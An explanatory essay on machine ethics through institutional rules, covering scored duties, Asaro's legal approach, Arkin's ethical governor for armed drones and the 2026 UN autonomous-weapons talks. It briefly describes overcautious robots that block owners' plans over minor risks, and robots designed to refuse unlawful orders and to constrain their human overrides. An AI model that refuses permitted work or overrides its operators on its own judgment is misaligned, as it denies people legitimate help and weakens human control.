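# Rule-Following and Organisational Policy as a Model of Machine Ethics in Robots

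## Moral theory, law and policy as sources of a robot's rules

Machine ethics is the study of how to make machines act within ethical, legal or social norms. Some researchers pick a moral theory of right action and try to program it into a machine. Others take written rules that are already in force, such as the laws of war, a hospital's code, traffic law or a company's instructions to its staff, and build a robot to follow them. These are institutional rules, and their authority comes from the body that issued them, not from a moral theory. An organisational policy is an institutional rule that an organisation sets for its own staff and machines.

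These starting points can diverge over a single choice. In Robohub's *Teaching robots to behave ethically* (2015), for example, the psychologist Bertram Malle imagined a robot nurse whose cancer patient begs for more morphine while the supervising doctor is unavailable to approve it.

A consequentialist robot predicts the outcomes of its possible actions and picks the action with the best score. Suppose, for illustration, that pain relief counts for 5 points and a fatal overdose for −1,000. If the robot estimates the chance of an overdose at one in a hundred, giving the dose scores 5 − 10 = −5 and withholding it scores 0, so the robot withholds it. If the estimate is one in a thousand, giving the dose scores 5 − 1 = 4, so the robot gives it. The decision depends on the estimate and the weights, and somebody has to supply both.

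Designers who begin from a duty-based moral theory would have the robot compare duties. Susan and Michael Anderson did this for a milder case, which *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics* (Hooker and Kim, 2018) describes in detail. A patient refuses to take a medicine on time, and the medicine would bring only a little comfort. The machine can notify an overseer or keep quiet. Each option is scored on avoiding harm, doing good and respecting the patient's autonomy. Notifying scores (0, 1, −2) and keeping quiet scores (0, −1, 2). The Andersons relied on biomedical ethicists' judgment that keeping quiet is right. A learning program then derived a general principle from a set of such judged cases, which is that the machine should challenge a patient's decision if the decision is not fully autonomous and involves either any harm or a severe loss of benefit. Applying this principle to the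 morphine request is a stretch, since the Andersons derived it from other cases, but it would have the robot resist the request if pain had clouded the patient's judgment and the extra dose was dangerous.

Suppose a hospital's policy forbids any dose above the prescription without a doctor's approval, and requires staff who cannot reach the doctor to page the one on call and record the request. A robot following this policy that could not reach the doctor would withhold the morphine, send the page and record the request. It would not estimate the overdose risk or assess the patient's autonomy, because the people who drafted the policy already did that work, whether or not they did it well. If they forgot to provide for an on-call doctor, the patient would stay in pain.

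### Kinds of ethical machine

In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), the philosopher James Moor classified machines by the role ethics plays in them. An ethical impact agent is any machine whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not, such as the robotic camel jockeys of Qatar, which reduced the exploitation of children as riders. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, as a cash machine does when it pays out the right sum. An explicit ethical agent can identify and process ethical information about a variety of situations and work out a reasonable resolution when principles conflict. A full ethical agent also has consciousness, intentionality and free will; normal adult humans are the standard example. Moor wanted researchers to aim for explicit agents, since full agents might never exist and implicit ones are "too little".

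A machine can follow a policy implicitly or explicitly. A morphine cabinet that opens only with a doctor's code is an implicit agent, because its wiring enforces the policy and nothing inside it represents the policy. A robot that stores the policy as statements and works out which ones apply in a given situation is an explicit agent. Dennis and Slavkovik, in *Machines That Know Right And Cannot Do Wrong* (2018), prefer implicit agents wherever they are adequate, because engineers can evaluate their behaviour during development and give assurances in advance. They see explicit agency as the only option where the setting is too complex or unpredictable for engineers to do this.

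Designers also differ in how they get norms into the machine. *Artificial Morality* (Allen, Smit and Wallach, 2005) distinguishes top-down designs, which start from principles that people have already worked out, from bottom-up designs, in which the machine develops its standards from examples or training. Hybrids combine the two. The labels can be confusing because the roboticist Alan Winfield (2025) swapped them in a talk that cites the same scheme, calling training top-down and rules bottom-up.

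A robot that holds institutional rules is a top-down design in the original sense. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, point out that the attraction of such designs is their predictability. But people seldom write down what they know with the structure and detail that a program needs, and the programmer who fills the gaps may lose or distort something. Malle leaned towards learning for a related reason. Malle speculated that people may know more norms than words, and that a robot would have to learn them as children do, through observation and instruction. But Malle also thought that robots with narrow roles would need far fewer norms, since a robot in a senior home does not need to know the norms of a kindergarten. Having fewer norms to specify also helps a designer who works from a written code.

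### Why a policy is not a moral theory

Philosophers call an ethical theory deontological if it judges actions by rules or duties, and Kant's is the most famous. A robot with a hospital's rulebook resembles a deontological agent only in form, though the form may be identical.

Hooker and Kim show what a rule looks like when it comes out of a theory. They treat every action as having the form "if these reasons apply, do this", and then they test the reasons. An agent *a* with reasons *C* for an action *A* passes only if

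$$\Diamond P\big(C(a) \wedge A(a) \wedge \forall x\,(C(x) \Rightarrow A(x))\big)$$

Here *P* means "it is physically possible that", and the diamond means "the agent can rationally believe that". The agent must therefore be able to rationally believe that it could still have those reasons and carry out the action if everyone with the same reasons did likewise. Someone who steals a watch because the shop has left it unguarded fails the test. If everyone with that chance took it, the shop would lock the watches up and the chance would be gone. A nurse who handed out extra morphine because the cupboard was open would presumably fail for the same reason.

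The hospital may forbid the same act, but its rule binds staff because the hospital issued it, and would bind them equally if it were mediocre. Tolmeijer and colleagues make a similar point about rule utilitarianism, the view that people should adopt whichever rules maximise well-being. A rule-utilitarian machine and a Kantian one could have the same rules, but the rules would be binding for different reasons, and an institution's authority is another possible reason.

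The rules also change in different ways. If a hospital committee votes on Monday to raise the dose that nurses may give without approval, a robot that gives the larger dose from Tuesday acts correctly. But such a vote cannot change whether an action passes Hooker and Kim's test.

Policy and moral theory also differ in what counts as a mistake. To check a robot against a policy, an inspector compares its conduct with the text and, where the text is unclear, asks the body that issued it or goes to court. No body has that authority over moral theory, and theorists dispute the standard itself. Hooker and Kim object that the Andersons' scores cannot protect an innocent manager whose company has her jailed to please the stock market. Violating her autonomy would have to score −10,001 to block the plan if 10,000 stockholders gained a point each, but only −2 if there were a single stockholder. Policy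 and moral theory can also treat intentions differently. In an example from Tolmeijer and colleagues, John means to deceive Sally about the shortest way to work but, being misinformed, tells her the truth. A Kantian condemns him, but an inspector applying a policy on giving correct directions would find no violation.

Institutions also tend to demand less than theories do. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, concluded that perfect moral machines are impossible, because the problems that each of the main theories poses are mostly too costly to solve in full. Finding the best combination of just 30 options, to take Stenseke's illustration, can mean comparing 1,073,741,823 of them. A ward's rulebook does not ask for the best combination of anything. (Stenseke finds trouble in logical reasoning and in the meaning of rules too, so a long rulebook has its own costs.)

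Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics come from his science fiction, and no real institution ever issued them. A robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with that law. It must protect its own existence unless doing so conflicts with either of the others. The laws read like regulations, and in the stories they appear in the 56th edition of a handbook. Moor observed that they go wrong when applied thoroughly. The ban on harm through inaction might oblige robots to roam the world preventing injuries, and a robot assistant might block its owner's plans because most plans carry some risk. Asimov's laws have no issuing body that could narrow the word "harm", add an exception or rule on a disputed case.

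*Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020) classes Asimov's laws as consequentialist rather than deontological, despite their form as rules, because they mostly forbid outcomes. Winfield came to the same view of a robot modelled on the laws, which works by predicting consequences. In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015), he reported that a philosopher who had read the paper about the robot told him it implements consequentialist ethics.

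### The vocabulary of rules

Anyone who turns the sentences of a rulebook into a program needs terms for their functions. Most of these terms come from deontic logic, the formal logic of what is obligatory, permitted and forbidden.

| Term | Meaning | Example from the ward |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation | An action the robot must take | Record every dose. |
| Permission | An action the robot may take or leave | The robot may fetch water without asking. |
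| Prohibition | An action the robot must not take | Give no morphine above the prescription. |
| Defeater | A stated circumstance in which a rule does not apply or another response replaces it | The ban lapses once the on-call doctor approves a dose by telephone. |
| Rule conflict | A situation in which no available action satisfies every rule that applies | One rule requires staff to relieve severe pain at once, and another forbids the only drug that would do it. |
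| Open texture | Vagueness that leaves new cases to judgement | Staff may act alone "in an emergency". Is severe pain an emergency? |

In the standard logic, these operators can be defined in terms of one another. An action is forbidden if omitting it is obligatory, and permitted if it is not forbidden. This is awkward for robots, because anything the drafters failed to mention counts as permitted. A cautious hospital might prefer to confine the robot to actions that the code expressly allows, so the programmer has to know which of the two the hospital meant.

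Tolmeijer and colleagues note that if a rule admits no exceptions, programmers must amend it for every exception they discover, and it grows extremely long. A non-monotonic logic, in which new information can overturn an earlier conclusion, lets them keep the rule short and store the exceptions separately as defeaters. When rules conflict, programmers can rank them, provided somebody with authority decides which matters more. Open texture is harder to handle, because no operator determines whether a particular patient's pain amounts to an emergency.

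### Asaro's case for starting from law

Asaro (2006) argued in *What Should We Want From a Robot Ethic?* that legal theory is better than moral theory for deciding who is responsible when a robot does harm. Philosophers have no single accepted moral theory and only a few accepted norms, while courts settle who is responsible in criminal and civil cases even though judges disagree. Engineers will also probably first face the demand for ethical robots as a legal requirement, so the law will shape what they build before philosophers agree on a moral theory.

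The law also deals with parties that are neither plain tools nor full moral agents. Children cannot sign contracts and do not carry full responsibility for what they do. A corporation is not a single person, but a court can make it pay damages for a badly designed product. Asaro put robots on the same continuum from tools to moral agents and treated each one as part of a socio-technical system, meaning the machine together with the people who design, make and use it. Courts can then hold several of those people responsible without first settling what moral agency is.

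This argument concerns liability and does not show that a law-abiding robot will behave well. Asaro granted that moral and legal responsibility differ, and offered legal responsibility as a starting point. Tolmeijer and colleagues call the law a "second-best solution" as a standard for testing ethical machines, because it does not cover most everyday morality. Lying is legal in most contexts, but people would be outraged by a robot that deceived them all day. Advocates of law-following AI go further than Asaro. They want agents designed to refuse illegal orders and illegal means, which makes the law a constraint on the machine's own choices.

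Asaro recognised that building a policy into a robot also builds in the policy's problems. A hospital robot that dispenses drugs could serve patients in the order they arrive. In an epidemic, with stocks low, the hospital might want it to compare patients' needs, but reasonable people disagree about how to do that. If engineers build the established policy into the robot, they take one side of the disagreement and enforce it on every patient. Asaro proposed treating such a robot like any other institutional policy, so that people could challenge it and hold the hospital and the manufacturer accountable for it. But policies also shield people from blame. Staff who apply a rule they think is wrong can say they were only following it, and Asaro feared that people would similarly use robots to avoid responsibility for what they do through them.

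Asaro was more relaxed about driving. He suggested that a car that obeys traffic law may need no ethical theory, but his argument relies heavily on the assumption that legislators have "presumably" written those laws so that they do not directly conflict.

### What designers had built by 2020

Tolmeijer and colleagues collected 49 papers describing 48 ethical machines, and had two philosophers and a computer scientist sort them by type of ethical theory. Of the 50 resulting entries, 15 are purely deontological and another nine combine duties with something else, so just under half have a deontological element. Nine are purely consequentialist. The newest entries date from 2018, before language models began to control robots.

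The survey has no category for machines that followed institutional rules, so its figures don't show how many there were. Its deontological group includes both the Andersons' scored duties and a program that worked from a professional code for engineers. Its hybrids include the design for a weapon with an ethical governor, a module that checks the laws of war before it lets the weapon fire. The survey's count of papers by domain is more informative. Almost three in four proposed ethics for machines in general, but institutional rules nearly always belong to a particular domain. More than half of the papers offered only an informal evaluation or none.

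Tolmeijer and colleagues wanted future designers to combine ethical theory with the norms that experts in each domain already accept. Nallur proposed domain-specific ethics as an intermediate step, because people do not expect the same conduct from a driverless car as from a care robot. But Nallur doubted that rules fixed in advance could be enough, since an autonomous machine will encounter situations its designer never anticipated.

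## A weapon that checks the laws of war before firing

Armies already work from written rules of the kind a machine might follow. The laws of war, also called international humanitarian law, are institutional rules that states have made together through treaties and long-standing custom, and they bind every side in an armed conflict. Rules of engagement are organisational policy, an army's own orders about when, where and against whom its troops may use force on a particular mission.

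Between 2007 and 2009 Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, designed a module that would hold both sets of rules and check them before an armed robot fired. The US Army Research Office funded the work. Arkin called the module an ethical governor, after the mechanical governor that kept James Watt's steam engines running within safe bounds. Other software picks targets, plans missions and proposes actions. The governor sits between this software and the weapons, where it can block a shot or change how the robot takes it.

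### From a proposed shot to a decision

The prototype handles every proposed attack in the same order:

1. The robot's controller proposes an action, such as firing on a group of soldiers.
2. An evidence generator turns sensor readings, maps and mission data into logical statements, for example that the target is inside a kill zone (an area where the mission's orders allow attacks) or that it is close to a medical facility. It rebuilds these statements each time the controller proposes something.
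3. A logic interpreter compares the statements with every active prohibition. If even one prohibition applies, the governor blocks the shot.
4. The interpreter then looks for an obligation to fire. If it finds none, the governor blocks the shot, although nothing forbids it.
5. A collateral damage estimator searches for a weapon and a release position that would destroy the target at an acceptable cost to everything around it.
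6. The last component, the lethality permitter, passes the action to the weapons or suppresses it. After a suppression the robot resumes its mission, and the governor reports which rule was responsible, so that the planning software or a human commander can try something else.

The algorithm starts only if the robot has authority to use lethal force and somebody has accepted responsibility for it. The robot must also have identified the target with enough certainty. Let *D* stand for that identification, *F* for each prohibition that might apply, *O* for each obligation, and *P* for the discovery of a proportionate way to strike. The test is then

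$$\text{Fire} \iff D \wedge \neg(F_1 \vee \dots \vee F_m) \wedge (O_1 \vee \dots \vee O_n) \wedge P$$

The governor is stricter than standard deontic logic because it allows a shot only if a rule requires it, so the robot holds its fire when no rule mentions the shot. This protects against gaps in the list of obligations but not in the list of prohibitions. If mission orders require attacks on convoys and nobody has encoded the legal protection of dams, only the estimate of collateral damage could stop the robot from firing on a convoy that is crossing a dam.

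In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and Duncan insist that a weapon should fire only when it has an obligation to, not just permission, because an obligation makes responsibility for a killing easier to assign.

### Two memories

The governor stores the laws of war in long-term memory because they seldom change, and two people must authorise any edit to them there. A mission's rules of engagement go into short-term memory because they change from one mission to the next. The division roughly follows who may issue each rule, since a commander can redraw a kill zone but has no authority to repeal the protection of hospitals.

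The long-term memory, which holds the laws of war, contains only prohibitions. The short-term memory, which holds the mission's orders, contains both prohibitions and obligations. The laws of war can therefore stop the robot from firing, but only the mission's orders can require it to fire.

Each rule is a record with several fields. The prototype's rule on cultural property looks like this:

| Field | Entry |
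|---|---|
| Type | Prohibition |
| Origin | Laws of war |
| Active | Yes |
| Brief description | Cultural proximity prohibition |
| Full description | The ban on attacking cultural property, such as buildings for religion, art or science |
| Logical form | TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark |

A further field, the classification, places the rule under a heading such as military necessity or proportionality and sets the order in which the interpreter processes the rules. The descriptions let an operator read why the governor allowed or refused a shot, and have no effect on the robot's behaviour.

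The rule's full description does not match its logical form. The legal text protects a building, but the formula rules out any target near one. Somebody also had to decide how many metres count as near, because the legal text gives no figure. The formula has no exception for soldiers who use a church as a firing position, though the laws of war do make exceptions of that sort. For this rule the programmers erred on the side of caution, which is probably right for a weapon, but a robot that obeys the rule is following their interpretation of the law.

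### The cemetery and the convoy

Arkin's team tested the governor in a simulator. A pilotless aircraft flew a set route over two kill zones, with orders to attack groups of enemy soldiers, small convoys and tanks. It carried four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound GBU-12 bombs. The team set the controller to attack every enemy it identified so that the governor would have attacks to check.

In the first scenario, the aircraft finds enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery, inside a kill zone. The controller proposes to fire. The evidence generator records that the target is a group of soldiers, that the aircraft has identified it, and that it is inside the kill zone and near a cultural landmark. The identification and the nearby landmark together meet the conditions of the prohibition in the table, so the governor suppresses the attack and reports the reason.

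This is a rule conflict, since the mission's orders require an attack on the soldiers and the laws of war forbid it. The governor resolves it by checking prohibitions first, so no obligation can outweigh a prohibition. The scene re-enacts an event the Associated Press reported in September 2006, in which the US military declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral. The program reached the same decision, but this is weak evidence for the design because the researchers knew the military's decision when they chose the scene and wrote the rule.

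In the second, harder scenario, the aircraft finds an enemy convoy with a hospital close by to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a stationary taxi to the south. No prohibition applies to the convoy itself, and the order to engage enemy convoys obliges the aircraft to attack, so the governor searches for a weapon and a release position. It rejects one position for the GBU-12 because the blast would damage the hospital, and others because it would damage the apartment building. Eventually it finds one that spares both buildings and permits the strike, although the bomb may kill the people in the taxi.

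### Where the rules give way to a calculation

No prohibition protected the taxi. Its occupants' fate depended on a table that sets a ceiling on collateral damage for each level of military necessity, on a scale from 1 (low) to 5 (high):

| Military necessity of the target | Most collateral damage the governor accepts |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 or 4 | Medium |
| 5 | High |

Arkin's team made up these values and the statistics for each weapon for the demonstration. The convoy rated a 2, so the governor could permit low collateral damage, and the possible deaths in the taxi counted as low.

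The search works through the weapons, starting with the most effective. For a weapon *w*, the estimator considers every release position *p* that would destroy the target without breaking a prohibition, and picks the one with the least harm:

$$p^* = \arg\min_{p}\, H(w,p), \qquad \text{accepted if } H(w,p^*) \le L(n)$$

*H* is the predicted harm, which the designers call carnage. It covers damage to buildings and casualties among civilians, friendly troops and the enemy. *L(n)* is the limit from the table for a target of necessity *n*. If *H* exceeds the limit even at the best position, the program switches to a less effective weapon. If no weapon keeps *H* within the limit, the program does not fire.

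Arkin's team correctly described this calculation as utilitarian, since the machine compares its options by their expected harm. The governor relies on rules alone until it has permission to attack. After that, it chooses by consequences among the options its prohibitions allow, so Tolmeijer and colleagues were right to list it among their hybrids.

A prohibition protects the hospital at every level of necessity, but only the table protects the apartment building. If a commander had rated the same convoy a 5, the table would not have ruled out a position that wrecked the building.

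The order of the search also matters, because the program accepts the first weapon that meets the limit. It minimises harm among the positions for that weapon, not among all the weapons on board. In the team's invented statistics, a GBU-12 has a 90% chance of destroying a small convoy and can kill civilians within 2,000 feet. A Hellfire has a 20% chance and a radius of 20 feet. The governor found an acceptable position for the bomb, so it never considered the missiles, which might well have spared the taxi. Four Hellfires with independent chances of 20% would succeed at least once about 59% of the time (1 − 0.8⁴). Choosing between a 59% chance with the taxi safe and a 90% chance with its passengers at risk is a moral decision, and the programmers made it when they set the order of the search.

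### Arkin's case for the design

In a chapter for the UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2017), Arkin argued that robots might eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers do, though he did not claim that their decisions would be perfect. A soldier who is unsure whether an approaching figure is armed may shoot out of fear. A robot has no need to protect itself, so it can wait, or move closer and risk destruction. It does not get angry or panic. It may come to have better sensors than a human, and it can combine reports from many sources faster.

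Arkin also mentioned scenario fulfilment, the tendency of people under stress to fit new information into the story they already believe. He said this probably played a part when the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Finally, a robot serving alongside soldiers could report the violations it saw, and the soldiers might behave better if they knew this.

Arkin and colleagues discuss a video from an Apache helicopter in which the crew fires on three insurgents planting a bomb, killing two and wounding the third. The pilot is then told to kill the wounded man. Under the governor's algorithm, a robot that recognises a target as wounded or surrendering instead treats him as a non-combatant and calls friendly forces to take him prisoner.

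Most of these advantages belong to robots in general and would be just as useful to a robot with terrible orders. The governor adds a check that runs before every shot. Researchers disagree about which ethical framework a machine should have, but Arkin regarded just war theory as the agreed basis of the laws of war. He therefore built the governor around law, so that a weapons designer could start from rules that states have already accepted. This resembles Asaro's argument for starting from law. Arkin and colleagues also accept Asaro's warning that a robot with a built-in policy enforces a particular morality, which in their design comes from international conventions.

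Simulations with invented weapon statistics cannot show whether robots would outperform soldiers, which is an empirical question. Arkin wrote in 2017 that the field was at a very early stage and that battlefield use was probably a decade or two away. By then he could cite uses outside combat. One group had adapted the governor, using rules from occupational therapy manuals, for a small humanoid robot that steps in when relations between a Parkinson's patient and a caregiver deteriorate. Researchers at the US Naval Postgraduate School had used similar constraints to keep an underwater vehicle out of forbidden areas while it completed a search.

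### Telling a target from a civilian

The governor reasons about labels such as "enemy convoy" and depends on the robot's perception to get them right. Arkin's team called accurate identification a major assumption of the research. Each label comes with a degree of certainty, and the robot may attack only if that exceeds a threshold fixed before the mission. Even if the certainty estimates are accurate, a threshold of 95% could let through one mistaken target in twenty. The laws of war don't specify a threshold, and a higher one would mean fewer mistakes but more enemies left alone.

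Arkin replies that a robot below the threshold can hold its fire or manoeuvre for a better view, which a frightened soldier might not do. That does not help when the robot is wrong but its confidence is above the threshold.

Some relevant facts are also hard for any sensor to detect. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus. An army uses the bus to carry troops, which makes it a lawful target, then returns it to civilian service before the strike arrives, but the bus looks the same throughout. Tanks, warships and military radars are safer targets for a machine because they are military by nature, however they are being used at the time.

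People are harder still to assess, because a combatant who is wounded or trying to surrender is no longer a lawful target. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a significant risk of breaking the law. It wants states to ban autonomous weapons that a person's presence can trigger and to limit all others to targeting objects that are military by nature. The first proposal would rule out an autonomous attack on the soldiers at the cemetery even if they left the funeral and walked into an empty field. The second might allow the strike on the convoy if it consisted of armoured vehicles, but not if the vehicles were borrowed trucks.

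### Putting a number on "excessive"

The laws of war forbid an attack that can be expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. "Excessive" is a clear case of open texture. The governor needs a definite answer, so its design replaces the word with the table of necessity and collateral damage.

In his 2017 chapter, Arkin acknowledged the difficulties that researchers in machine ethics have had in encoding rules. The rules are abstract, and their conditions are imprecise and can mean different things in different contexts. Their conclusions can be too vague to act on, and the rules often conflict. Proportionality seems to have all of these problems.

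The governor's arithmetic is easy, but its inputs are hard to choose. Someone must rate the convoy a 2 rather than a 3, decide how many deaths separate low damage from medium, and decide how a wrecked building compares with an injured passenger. A military lawyer would have to make the same kind of judgements, but could make them about this particular convoy and taxi, while the people who write the table must make them in advance for every convoy.

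Deciding in advance has some advantages. People can inspect a table and argue about it when they aren't under fire, and they can insist that every robot use the same one. Arkin and colleagues require the system to explain to its operator, before a mission, how it will determine a proportional response. The operator can then see how the judgement will be made, though it may still be wrong.

### Who answers for the shot

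The philosopher Robert Sparrow raised an objection that would apply even to a robot with flawless perception. He granted that robots might one day distinguish war crimes from legitimate force but argued, in Arkin and colleagues' summary, that war can be just only if someone is responsible when a war crime occurs. If a fully autonomous robot commits one, the obvious person to blame is the officer who sent it. Sparrow thought this would be unjust to both the officer and the victims, and concluded that any use of such robots is unethical.

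Arkin and colleagues reply first that armies already use weapons with some autonomy, such as cruise missiles and the Phalanx gun that defends ships, and that people do not generally consider these unethical. Anti-personnel mines are the exception, but people object to them because they cannot tell a soldier from a child, not because nobody is responsible for them. This reply has some force, but a person chooses a cruise missile's target, so the precedent becomes weaker as robots choose more of their own targets.

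Their main answer is to assign responsibility explicitly before the robot leaves. They built part of a program for this, called the responsibility advisor. It checks the operator's identity, authority and date of training. The operator picks a mission that a superior has already approved, then reads and accepts its obligations one at a time. After each one, the program shows relevant cases from the news. It then presents any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training. Finally, the operator types their name to accept responsibility for the mission, and the advisor passes the rules to the governor.

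The people who write the rules of engagement and those who translate them into code also bear responsibility. Arkin and colleagues note that badly worded or explained rules have already contributed to soldiers' deaths and to violations of the laws of war.

The advisor also controls overrides. An operator can stop a permitted shot alone and at once. Forcing a shot that the governor has refused takes two people, ideally the operator and an immediate superior, who must first read and tick off each rule they are about to break. The system then reports the override to military lawyers and to international authorities. Arkin and colleagues suggest that it may be wiser to leave this second override out altogether, so that the machine can err only by not firing. (They also think that a robot should refuse an unlawful order.)

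In their design both overrides reverse the governor's answer through an "exclusive or":

$$\text{final permission} = \text{governor} \oplus \text{override}$$

Taken literally, this is hazardous. Suppose an operator uses the override to stop a permitted shot, and a moment later the governor's output changes to "do not fire". The override would then reverse that output and permit the shot. The requirement for two people ought to prevent this, but a working system would need to separate the override that stops a shot from the one that permits it.

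A signature identifies someone to blame, but Sparrow had already considered blaming the commander and found it unjust, because the commander controls so little. The design answers him better by making the rules explicit and not letting the robot learn new ones during a mission, so an operator who has read them can foresee much of what it will do. That makes it fairer to hold the operator responsible for a mission whose rules were bad. It does much less to justify blaming the operator when the rules were good and the robot mistook a wedding party for a group of soldiers, because reading the rules would not have warned the operator of that mistake. Arkin and colleagues themselves say it would be naïve to expect the advisor to solve every problem of responsibility. Their own test, in which an experimenter played an untrained user, established only that the program displayed the right obligations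 and prohibitions. They left it to later experiments to find out whether operators who use the program break the law less often.

### Autonomous weapons law in late 2026

States have debated rules for these weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose members decide by consensus. The December 2025 draft by a group of government experts (GGE), *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), describes lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) as weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. An aircraft with Arkin's governor would fit this description even if a commander had chosen its kill zones and types of target, because under the draft, setting such parameters does not exclude a weapon.

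Much of the draft would suit Arkin. It calls for limits on the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks, and for a way to deactivate the weapon promptly. It would not let a weapon significantly change its mission parameters, for instance by learning in real time, without human intervention.

Two of the draft's provisions are harder to reconcile with the governor. The draft says the laws of war impose obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines". On this view, a governor can neither obey nor break the law. People use it to try to meet their own obligations, and they remain responsible for the result. The draft also calls for a human to assess the legal obligations, particularly those concerning the effects of selecting and attacking targets. An operator who reviews every rule before take-off might meet this requirement. But if the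 assessment has to concern the particular convoy and taxi, having the governor make it on board does not meet the requirement.

The experts later revised the text, and nearly 130 countries agreed on a version in early September 2026. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described it as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. According to a transcript from the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the group's chair told a preparatory meeting that the final version still required human judgement and control. Austria complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were missing.

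The review conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the experts will instead spend 2027 and 2028 preparing an "instrument", and states will then decide whether it will be binding. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that a proposal on the last night contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3.30 a.m., "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed.

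A designer who wants to encode the law therefore still has only the general laws of war to work from, because there is no binding code for autonomous weapons. States disagree about whether that is enough. Russia contends that existing law already covers these weapons, and the United States prefers voluntary norms. Jurist reports that most of the participating governments hold that the laws of war were never meant for automated targeting decisions. Their complaint resembles the one about the word "excessive", since the drafters could leave a term open because they assumed a person would interpret it on the spot.

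The laws of war have no equivalent of a hospital committee that can fix an unclear rule at its next meeting. Under the convention's consensus rule, a single state can block a clarification that all the others want. Russia told the preparatory meeting that each state should choose its own forms of human control, while Austria warned of a myriad of national interpretations. Two armies could load the same treaties into the same governor, fill in the table of necessity and collateral damage differently, and both claim that their robots comply with the law.

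## A hospital that proves its robots will follow its code

A hospital can give all its robots the same code because one management decides what the code contains. It is harder to find out, before the robots start work, whether they will follow it. *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots* (Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello, 2006) proposed letting a robot act only when a computer can prove that the code permits the action. All three researchers worked at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute (RPI) in New York State, and a grant from the US Air Force's research laboratory partly funded their work.

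They wanted proof because they distrusted testing. A robot that has behaved well in a thousand trials may still behave badly in the next, but a proof covers every case that fits its assumptions.

### From a code to a proof

The hospital's overseers begin by choosing a code. Bringsjord and colleagues favour no particular moral theory and would let a hospital combine several, for example by using utilitarian rules for painkiller doses and duty-based rules for mercy killing. Ethicists who know the ward can add rules about particular procedures. Programmers then translate the code into formulas of a deontic logic. They add general truths, such as those about the order of events in time, and local facts, such as the hospital's floor plan. A theorem prover, a program that searches for a chain of valid steps from some formulas to another, can then derive what the code implies.

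The robots must meet two conditions. They take only permitted actions, and they carry out every relevant obligation, except where obligations tie or conflict.

A robot that needs proof that an action is permitted can't treat it as permitted just because the drafters forgot to mention it. If the code contains nothing about fetching water, a prover can derive neither that fetching water is forbidden nor that it is permitted, so the robot doesn't fetch any. (Arkin's weapon is stricter still, since it fires only when obligated to.) Bringsjord and colleagues therefore expect a real hospital code to classify every basic action a robot can take as permissible, forbidden or obligatory. They guess that the code and all the background facts would come to no more than four million formulas.

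Standard deontic logic has a drawback on a ward with several robots. It can express that a patient ought to get her medicine, but not which robot ought to bring it. The researchers therefore used a logic from the philosopher John Horty, which has one operator for "this agent sees to it that" and another for "this agent ought to see to it that". With the second operator, written ⊙, a rule from the kindest code in their example reads

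$$O^{*} \rightarrow \odot_{R_1} \neg\,\mathit{term}$$

In words, if code O* is in force, robot R1 ought to refrain from terminating a certain patient's life support.

The researchers also wanted overseers to be able to follow the proofs. Many theorem provers use resolution, a technique whose output hardly anyone can read, so the researchers chose natural deduction instead. It builds a proof by making suppositions and deriving their consequences, much as a mathematician would.

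### Two robots in intensive care

The example is set in 2020, then fourteen years away. Two robots work overnight in an intensive care unit. R1 looks after a patient on life support, who should come off it gradually as her strength returns. R2 looks after a patient in fair condition but extreme pain, whose medication is very expensive. R1 could end its patient's life support without authorisation so that her organs could save five people on waiting lists. R2 could delay its patient's medication to save money for the hospital, which is short of funds.

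Bringsjord and colleagues rank the four possible outcomes. The best is that neither robot does any harm. It is bad if only the medication is late, worse if only the life support ends, and worst if both happen. They then consider four codes that the hospital might adopt:

| Code | What the code requires | What happens | Does the code guarantee the best outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | R1 must end the life support. | R1's patient dies. R2 may or may not delay the medication. | No |
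| J* | As J, and R2 must delay the medication. | R1's patient dies and R2's patient stays in pain. | No |
| O | R2 must not delay the medication. | R2's patient gets relief. R1 may or may not end the life support. | No |
| O* | As O, and R1 must not end the life support. | Neither patient comes to harm. | Yes |

The "no" for code O means that no proof exists, not that R1's patient will die. R1 might well leave the life support alone, but nothing in O requires it to.

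Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg (2015), in *Automated Reasoning for Robot Ethics*, repeated the exercise in standard deontic logic with a theorem prover called Hyper. They assumed that O* was in force and that it was permissible for the best outcome not to occur. Hyper took 2.6 seconds to show that these assumptions contradict each other, and a second program took about as long. Furbach and his colleagues likewise found that only O* guarantees the best outcome.

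The logic is sound, but neither team put a robot on a ward. The example also covers only part of the method. It works out in advance what each code would lead to, but no robot in it has to find the proof that the method requires for each action.

### Obedience to a bad code

The method guarantees that a robot will obey its code, but whether the code is good depends on whoever chose it. Bringsjord and colleagues describe J as a very harsh utilitarian code. If a hospital adopted it, R1 would be obliged to end its patient's life support. Whatever is obligatory is also permitted, so R1 could prove that it may kill her, and doing so would satisfy both of the method's conditions.

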